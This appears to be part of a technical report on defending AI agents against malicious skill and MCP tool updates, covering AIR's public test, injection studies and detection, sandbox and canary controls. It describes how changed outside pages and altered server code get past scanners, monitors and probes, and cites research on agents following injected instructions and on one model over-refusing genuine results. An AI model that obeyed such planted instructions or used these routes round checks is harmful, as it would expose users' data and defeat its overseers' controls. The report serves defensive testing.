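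AIR is the only source for the number of agents, the corporate accounts and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace and promoted it in the same article, so it had a commercial reason to make the result sound alarming. Counting email addresses is also an imperfect way to count agents, since one person may run several agents and a security researcher may run the skill in a sandbox.

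There is better evidence for the weakness itself. The Hacker News says that the named scanners do check only the submitted package and that others had independently demonstrated the problem with outside links. Three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after someone vets the skill. AIR's test also showed that a public marketplace would accept such a skill and that people would install it, though how many did is uncertain.

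### Consent, leftover copies and a private alternative

Unlike an authorised red-team exercise, AIR's test ran a script on the computers of people who thought they had installed a useful tool. Neither news report mentions AIR asking these users, their employers or the marketplace's maintainers for permission. The script was harmless, but the users had no chance to refuse it, and AIR collected personal data from them. Running code on someone's computer under false pretences may also be illegal in many countries, even if it causes no damage.

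AIR could argue that people behave naturally only if they don't know about a test, and that publicity about a weakness this widespread protects more people than the test inconvenienced. Companies often run unannounced exercises for the first reason. But the employer authorises those exercises and someone who knows about them can stop them, while strangers recruited through an advertisement had neither protection.

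Removing the test skill is also harder in public. Each copy left on a user's machine still sends the agent to the same web address. If AIR let the domain lapse, someone else could register it and publish real attack instructions there for every agent that still had the skill. The news reports don't cover how AIR handled the remaining copies. A researcher who runs a test like this has to keep control of the domain for years or find every installation. Collecting email addresses at least makes it possible to contact users.

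Most of what AIR wanted to know didn't require the public:

| Question | Could a private test answer it? |
|---|---|
| Do the scanners notice when an outside page changes? | Yes, for scanners that the team can run itself; a hosted scanner needs its operator's agreement |
| Does an agent follow the changed page? | Yes, on test machines with a page on a test server |
| Would a marketplace accept the skill? | Only with the marketplace's help, for example if its owner agrees and doesn't warn the reviewers |
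| How many people would install it? | No, although an organisation can test its own staff |

Only the last question requires testing on strangers, and AIR's answer to it is the one outsiders can't confirm. Even in that test, AIR could have collected less data by counting requests for the outside page, or by having the script send a random number instead of an email address. Either count would have been rough, as the count of addresses was.

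### Controls for content that changes after review

The Expenses skill has the same weakness, because it sends the agent to a public page of daily allowances. The most reliable remedy is for the administrator to copy the allowances into the package, where the file hash covers them, and update the copy when the rates change. This works for a short table that changes once a year, but it would be tedious for documentation that changes every week.

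If the agent has to read the live page, the client can limit the page's effects. Expenses needs only place names and amounts, so a small program could extract those and discard all other text before the model sees it. For pages that can't be reduced this way, the client can refuse to run downloaded programs or install software until an administrator agrees. In AIR's test, this rule would have applied at the step where the harm began. Telling the model to treat outside text as information, not orders, is easier to set up but less reliable, because the model may follow the text anyway.

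A network allowlist, which lets the agent contact only approved addresses, would have stopped AIR's skill if the skill's outside page was not on the list. But an administrator who approves a skill may also approve the addresses it needs, and the list would then let the changed page through. It could still stop the agent from downloading a script from a different address or sending stolen data to one. The allowlist should cover every process the agent starts, or a downloaded script could bypass it.

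Repeated checks of the outside page can reveal the change, but with daily checks a harmful page can stay in use for almost a day. Checking the page each time the agent fetches it removes that delay and also covers servers that send different text to different visitors.

The Hacker News also recommends getting all new skills from one source that the organisation controls and giving agents as little access as possible. A single source makes it easier to find every skill with an outside link. Limited access would have reduced what a real attacker could reach, though it would not have stopped AIR's script from running.

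To test these controls, the team can host its own allowances page, approve the skill and then add a harmless marker instruction to the page, such as a request to open a canary address on the test server. It should repeat the test with only one control enabled at a time. The file hash check should raise no alert. If the allowlist blocks the canary address but nobody learns that the page has changed, the team records that the harm was blocked but the change went unnoticed.

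### Whether the model refuses

Some harmful updates will get past every scanner, and the last defence is then for the agent's model to refuse to follow them. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of this defence, using tool definitions. It had 1,348 test cases, built from 353 real tools on 45 MCP servers. In each, the model's context included an extra tool whose description contained a harmful instruction, and the user made an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model called one of the legitimate tools to carry out the instruction.

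Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, with the highest rate, 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks were unsuccessful because the model ignored the instruction, not because it detected a threat.

Attacks that changed one argument of an ordinary call, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, succeeding 46.7% of the time on average. The forwarding address in Meetings 1.1 has a similar effect. These models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't serve as estimates for a current agent. The distinction between ignoring an instruction and refusing it is still useful, because a model that overlooked an instruction once may follow it in the next run.

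Later work found equally few refusals when the harmful text was in a skill. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) started with 471 commands from a public library of security tests. Six language models each wrote a skill file for every command, describing it as a routine development step, which gave 2,826 files. Two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, then had to build a small web application in a folder that contained one of these files.

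Gemini CLI accepted the harmful step in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. An agent explicitly recognised the danger and refused in only 112 of 5,629 runs (1.99%). In another 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to the task. That prevented harm in those runs, but it would not help if the step looked relevant.

The researchers counted a command as "accepted", and the run as a success for the attacker, if the agent said it would run the command. They confirmed only one case in which a command ran. They attribute this to their test setup, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and restricted what it could write. This is plausible, but the study still measures stated intentions rather than damage. The instructions also told the agents to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking, which probably made them more compliant.

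Even the stated intentions were hard to score. Three language models judged each run, and their estimates of the success rate for Qwen Code were 22%, 72% and 95%. The researchers therefore checked a sample by hand and estimated the rate at 71%. A red team that uses a single model to judge whether its agent refused could get an estimate that is far off.

Ning and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for the harm itself, for example whether private data had reached the attacker's server. They tested eight combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code and Codex. The attack succeeded in up to 86.3% of cases when the skill was harmful from the start. Explicit refusals were again uncommon, and many attacks failed only because the agent never opened the altered file. The success rate was much higher in runs where the agent did open it.

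A model's caution in one setting may not carry over to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on harmful instructions in web pages, and none of 140 attacks succeeded. When the attacks used harmful skill files in coding tasks, they succeeded on average 33.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. The Sonnet average covers three ways of writing the attack, one of which worked in all 40 attempts, so the other two apparently never worked. An organisation that tested only those two would have concluded that the model was safe.

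A high refusal rate can also mean that the model refuses too much. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), models had to recommend a skill after reading search results. When the researchers planted results that promoted an invented skill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it in all 18 cases, while GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16. But Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer in the ten cases that the researchers also ran with genuine results. GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, showed a similar pattern in SkillLifeBench. Refusal tests therefore need a benign-update control as much as scanner tests do.

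### Why refusal says little about a change in code

All of these tests put harmful text where the model can read it. An update to an MCP server can instead change only the code, which the model never sees. When the model decides whether to make its first call to the updated tool, its context is the same as it would be with the approved version, so its chance of refusing is also the same. Being better at recognising harmful text would not help the model detect such an update before that call.

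In the postmark-mcp case, the model called the email tool with the correct recipient, so it had nothing to refuse. In SkillLifeBench, GPT-5.6-Sol likewise did nothing to prevent harm when a skill's behaviour changed but its description stayed the same.

The model may get a clue after the call if the tool's output looks odd, but the harm may already be done by then. An attacker can also avoid giving this clue by returning exactly what the old version would have returned.

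Skills with scripts are a partial exception, because a coding agent can open a script before running it. In one run, Qwen Code read the script that a skill told it to run, noticed that the script would open a sensitive system file, and refused to run it. Yang, Fu and colleagues cite this as a sign of real caution. But the agent has to choose to read the script, and it can't read a program on a remote server.

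A red team can measure the difference with two versions of Meetings. One adds a harmless marker instruction to the description of `create_event`, and the other sends the same marker from the server's code without changing any text. The team runs both many times with a live model and records whether the model refused and gave a reason, ignored the instruction or complied. The team should report a refusal rate only for the version with changed text. For the version with changed code, it should record that the model had no information that could have led it to refuse.

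## Detecting changed behaviour behind an unchanged definition

An update that changes only a tool's code gets past the model and the schema rules, and file hashes can't reveal it if the code runs on the publisher's machine. But the defender can call the tool and compare its outputs with earlier ones.

A tool keeps its behavioural identity if it gives the same answers to the test inputs as it did at approval. This criterion doesn't cover untested inputs or anything the tool does besides answering.

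### How ProbeID checks a tool

*ProbeID* implements this definition as a check. Suppose the `convert_currency` tool in Expenses 1.0 uses exchange rates stored in the package, so the same amount always gives the same answer. The check has five steps.

1. **Record trusted answers.** At approval, the verifier generates test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include extreme values, permitted options, and calls with and without optional arguments. The verifier sends them to the approved tool and stores the answers.
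2. **Remove fields that always change.** The verifier deletes twelve named fields, such as timestamps and request identifiers, then sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
3. **Draw secret probes.** At a later check, the verifier picks stored probes at random and sends them to the tool now in use. A server that could predict the probes could answer those correctly and change everything else.
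4. **Measure the distance.** The verifier compares each new answer with the stored one and averages the differences on a scale from 0 to 1. It can count the share of fields that differ within each answer, or simply score an answer as 1 if anything differs.
5. **Accept or abstain.** The verifier accepts the tool if the distance is below a threshold. If it has to choose between several tools, the nearest must also be clearly nearer than the next. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another check has to decide.

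The deleted fields include any named `date`. If Meetings returns such a field, an update that moved every event to the wrong day could pass. An organisation therefore has to adapt the list of deleted fields to each tool.

### How many probes the check needs

The main mathematical result in *ProbeID* covers a choice between several tools with the same description, only one of which is the approved tool. If the verifier picks the tool with the smallest distance, it chooses correctly with probability at least 1 − δ when

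m > (2/γ²) ln(2(n + k)/δ)

- *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- *n* is the number of tools in the original pool and *k* the number of lookalikes added to it, so *n* + *k* is the number of candidates.
- γ is the margin, the smallest amount by which a wrong tool's expected distance exceeds the approved tool's.
- δ is the highest acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

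With nine candidates, a margin of 0.5 and an acceptable error of 0.05, 2/γ² is 8 and ln(360) is about 5.89. Their product is about 47.1, so the verifier needs 48 probes per candidate. Doubling the number of candidates raises this to only 53, but halving the margin raises it to 189. An attacker therefore gains much more by changing fewer answers than by publishing more lookalikes. A verifier that can abstain needs about four times as many probes before the proof guarantees a decision.

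The proof assumes that the approved tool is among the candidates and that the stored answers came from an honest tool. The verifier must draw the probes at random, each answer must be independent of the others, and every wrong tool must answer some of the probes differently from the approved tool. A tool whose answers depend on earlier calls breaks the independence assumption.

A malicious update usually replaces the approved tool, so there is only one candidate and the bound above does not apply. In that case, the verifier accepts the tool if its distance is no more than

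s + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

where *s* is the approved tool's distance from itself when the verifier sends it the same probes twice. For a tool that always repeats its answers, *s* is 0. With δ at 0.05, the threshold is then 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. If an update raises the expected distance to 0.5, 30 probes are enough to refuse it with 95% probability. If it completely changes one answer in twenty, the expected distance is 0.05, which is below the threshold even with 512 probes.

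### What the check caught and missed

The researchers gave an agent 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers. They replaced four servers, mostly calculators and converters, with altered versions that had the same names and definitions. They repeated the agent's calls on the original servers to find wrong answers. They counted a task as affected if the agent received at least one wrong answer.

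| Check | Wrong answers received | Affected tasks | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of differing fields, up to 512 probes per tool | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Any difference, up to 32 probes per tool | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

Neither check refused an unaltered tool. The one that used fewer resources did about as well as the other because these tools normally repeat their answers exactly. However, the researchers chose its settings after seeing earlier results, and a difference of one task is too small to show which check is better. Even the fall from 15 to 9 affected tasks, a reduction of 38 percentage points, is uncertain with so few tasks (95% interval 13 to 63).

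The benchmark recorded full task success with and without the altered servers, and with and without the check. The judge, which was the same model as the agent, did not detect the wrong values. An organisation that monitors only whether its agents complete their tasks could therefore miss this kind of attack.

All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose changes no probe triggered. One calculates a property of a table of numbers that the user has already stored under a name. The probes used invented names, so the original and the altered tool both reported a missing table. The other converts several measurements at once, and the generator produced only seven different inputs for it, none of which triggered the change. Both tools had a distance of zero and would pass however many times the verifier repeated those probes. A team should therefore add probes based on real use, including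 any setup calls that a tool needs.

A further test used 38 read-only tools and changes that the researchers had chosen in advance. A change affecting one input in twenty passed the check on 14 of the 22 local tools whose schemas allowed enough different inputs. A stricter rule, which the researchers added after seeing these results, caught all of these changes but also rejected every harmless update that changed the tools' answers. Even the original rule rejected all 16 tools whose error messages the researchers had only reworded. An organisation using this method has to record new trusted answers after each approved update.

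### Why seven changed tools are not seven attacks

The one-day comparison described earlier, in which 4 of 59 real tools had changed, began a longer study. After eleven weeks, *ProbeID* had found changes in 7 of the 59, although every server still had its recorded version number.

Three of the seven tools reported new weather data, as they should. The answers from a tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted further from the originals until none matched, probably because the service behind it had changed. For the other three, the wording of error messages changed after the reinstallation described earlier, when the installer could choose from a range of versions of a shared library. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these cases.

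The figure isn't an estimate of how often tools change across the ecosystem either, because the researchers chose 16 servers that were reputable, well used, read-only and free of access keys. Ten of the tools that looked perfectly stable had answered every probe with an error, so their stability is weak evidence of how they behave when working normally.

### Learning what is normal from real calls

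Probing requires extra calls, and the probes may differ from what users ask. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) instead establishes what is normal from the calls an agent makes anyway. Its altered servers give correct answers at first, then false or incomplete ones. A monitor called SHIELD records the structure of the correct answers, their usual range of numbers and how many records they contain. It then blocks answers that depart too far from this baseline. SHIELD can also use a language model to judge whether an answer is plausible, but the main results come from the fixed checks.

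Across six models and 360 tasks, the attack succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which an agent received an altered answer, compared with 42.7% when SHIELD was used. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer contained the false result or leaked a marker. SHIELD worked best when the change left an obvious trace, such as a missing field. When a server returned genuine data about the wrong company or place, the success rate fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%. SHIELD roughly halved the success of gradual changes, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a patient attacker could keep each step below the threshold.

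SHIELD also flagged 7.7% of honest calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe this rate as low, but if the errors were independent, about 70% of sessions with 15 honest calls would contain at least one false alarm. For an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day, this rate would cause alarm fatigue, which leads staff to silence alerts.

The timing of an update affects the two methods differently. *ProbeID* compares the tool's current answers with its answers from the day it was approved. SHIELD learns a new baseline in each session, so if an update arrives between sessions, it may treat the harmful version's first answers as normal. A team testing a monitor of this kind should release one update during a session and another between sessions. If the monitor misses only the one between sessions, it needs to retain the baseline it learned before the update.

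### Changes that answers alone don't reveal

Suppose Expenses 1.1 converts currencies correctly but also sends a canary credential to the test sink. Every answer matches, so *ProbeID* accepts the update. SHIELD would miss it too, because it inspects only what the server returns. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite postmark-mcp as an example of the threat, but SHIELD would not have detected the blind copies it sent if the tool had returned its usual confirmation.

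To detect such an update, the defender has to monitor what the tool does. *MCPShield* uses a language model to score changes in a server's behaviour from 1 to 5, reserving high scores for behaviour that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a test that uses a tool's description and settings to estimate which files the tool should need. The test then runs the server with fake credentials to see whether it discloses anything else.

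Detecting the email case requires inspecting the contents of network requests, because the blind copies went through the same service as legitimate mail. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) records the requests that servers send to outside services, including their parameters. A defender could use such a log to compare the recipients of each outgoing email with those in the agent's call and find the extra address.

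A tool that changes its answers on a set date passes every check before that date. For a local server, the team can run a copy in a sandbox with the clock set forward, but this only works if the chosen date falls after the change. The team can't do this with a remote server, which uses its own clock. A tool that changes for one employee will behave normally if the probes come from a test account. *ProbeID* acknowledges a related gap. Its check caught a tool that had begun to accept any access token, but it would miss one that accepted a single token known only to the attacker.

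For local tools that only read data, the defender can keep the approved version running in a sandbox and send it a copy of every real call. If an update changes the tool's behaviour only on a chosen date or for a targeted employee, the two versions would give different answers when that condition is met. If the client waits for the comparison, it can withhold the altered answer. This doubles the computing work and still won't detect a tool that steals data while returning correct answers. To test this defence, a team can make Expenses return a harmless marker to only one test account. Scheduled probes from other accounts should miss the change, and the comparison should catch it on the test account's first call.

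Tools whose answers vary even without tampering are harder to check. One weather tool in the *ProbeID* study answered identical calls so differently that its distance from itself was about 0.91. With 96 probes, the formula adds about 0.14 to this, which gives a threshold of 1.05. No distance can exceed 1, so the check accepted a version in which every answer was wrong. `convert_currency` could cause a similar problem if it used live exchange rates. The team can give both versions the same saved rates, or check only that the answer falls within a plausible range. If neither is possible, it should record the tool as unchecked.

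Probing is also risky for tools that change something. Each probe to `submit_claim`, for example, would submit a claim. In one experiment, a tool added to a running total at every call, so even the honest version failed to match its earlier answers. It passed once the researchers started each check with a fresh copy of the tool. A defender can do the same with a local server, but needs the publisher's help to reset a remote one.

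### Limiting the damage when detection fails

A harmful update that passes every check may still fail if the plugin can't reach anything valuable. To test this, the team can use a version of Expenses whose local server tries to open a canary credential and send it to the sink.

If a sandbox works, Expenses still converts currencies, the attempt to open the canary fails, and the sink stays empty. The team should also check whether anyone learns of the attempt. Many sandboxes leave out the user's files, so the server gets an ordinary "file not found" error and no alert follows.

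*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to MCP servers. A manifest lists the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders, web addresses and settings, and the server runs in a sandboxed container that denies it access to everything else.

Bühler and colleagues tested this with a server that tried to steal a private login key:

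| Restrictions | Server read the key? | Key left the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Network blocked | Yes | No |
| Full sandbox | No | No |

A team that checked only whether the key reached the sink would get the same result from both restricted versions. The simulation therefore needs to record file access as well as network traffic.

In further tests on public collections of malicious servers, the container stopped nine attacks, including a malicious update to a weather tool's description. All nine needed a file, command or address outside the granted permissions. Attacks that stayed within those permissions succeeded, including one that redirected a payment through a tool allowed to make payments. The container would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, because that server needed access to the email service for its ordinary work. The container added little delay,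 up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond per operation afterwards.

A malicious update can also change the plugin's permissions. Bühler and colleagues expect publishers to distribute the manifest with the server, so a new version could request more access. Their program for drafting manifests from source code agreed with human reviewers on 787 of 816 decisions, but if an organisation ran it on a harmful version, the draft might include the access that the attacker needs. The client should therefore keep the approved manifest and ask for approval again before widening it. Shen and colleagues point out that servers gain permissions with new features but rarely lose them when those features disappear, so the client should also remove access that the plugin no longer needs.

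The container installs the server's package before it restricts the network, so the team should run a separate test to check whether a harmless marker in the installation step can reach the sink. The container restricts only MCP servers, so a changed description could still lead the agent to open the canary with a file tool built into the client. The team should test that path separately too. For a remote server, the defender can limit only the data and account access that the server receives.

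If network limits work, the connection to the sink fails, a connection to an approved test address succeeds, and the log records the plugin and the blocked address. The successful connection rules out a broken network. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training AI agents, shows why a team should test the limits instead of trusting a setting. In one check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet because the software that created them ignored the label. In another, an unrelated process could run commands inside sandboxes that did block outgoing traffic, so the team should test connections in both directions.

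A network limit does not stop a plugin from sending private data to an address it is allowed to use. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found the same weakness in permissions for individual calls, which can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument. The team can confirm this for its own defences by putting canary text in a claim sent through `submit_claim`. If the network limit lets the claim through, as expected, the team should record that the limit doesn't cover the content of permitted calls.

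Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen login. In the simulation, the altered server sends a token for a test account to the sink. After the token expires, the team tries it from another machine, and the service should refuse it and log the attempt. Expiry helps less if the server also holds a longer-lived credential that can renew the token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that many MCP servers authorise access once and then store the resulting credentials or state. The team should also disable the plugin and confirm that the server can no longer renew its access.

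Canaries, such as fake files and credentials, can reveal harm that gets past the other controls. A working canary alerts a named person soon after someone opens the file or tries the credential. Each plugin should have its own canary, so that the alert shows which plugin to disable. The canary also has to be something the plugin would handle. A fake credential on the disk would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because the package copied only the emails that users sent. For an email plugin, the team can regularly use the plugin to send a test message containing a unique link to the team's own mailbox. An unexpected visit to the link would suggest that someone else has the message, but a thief may never open the link, so the absence of an alert doesn't prove that nobody copied the message.
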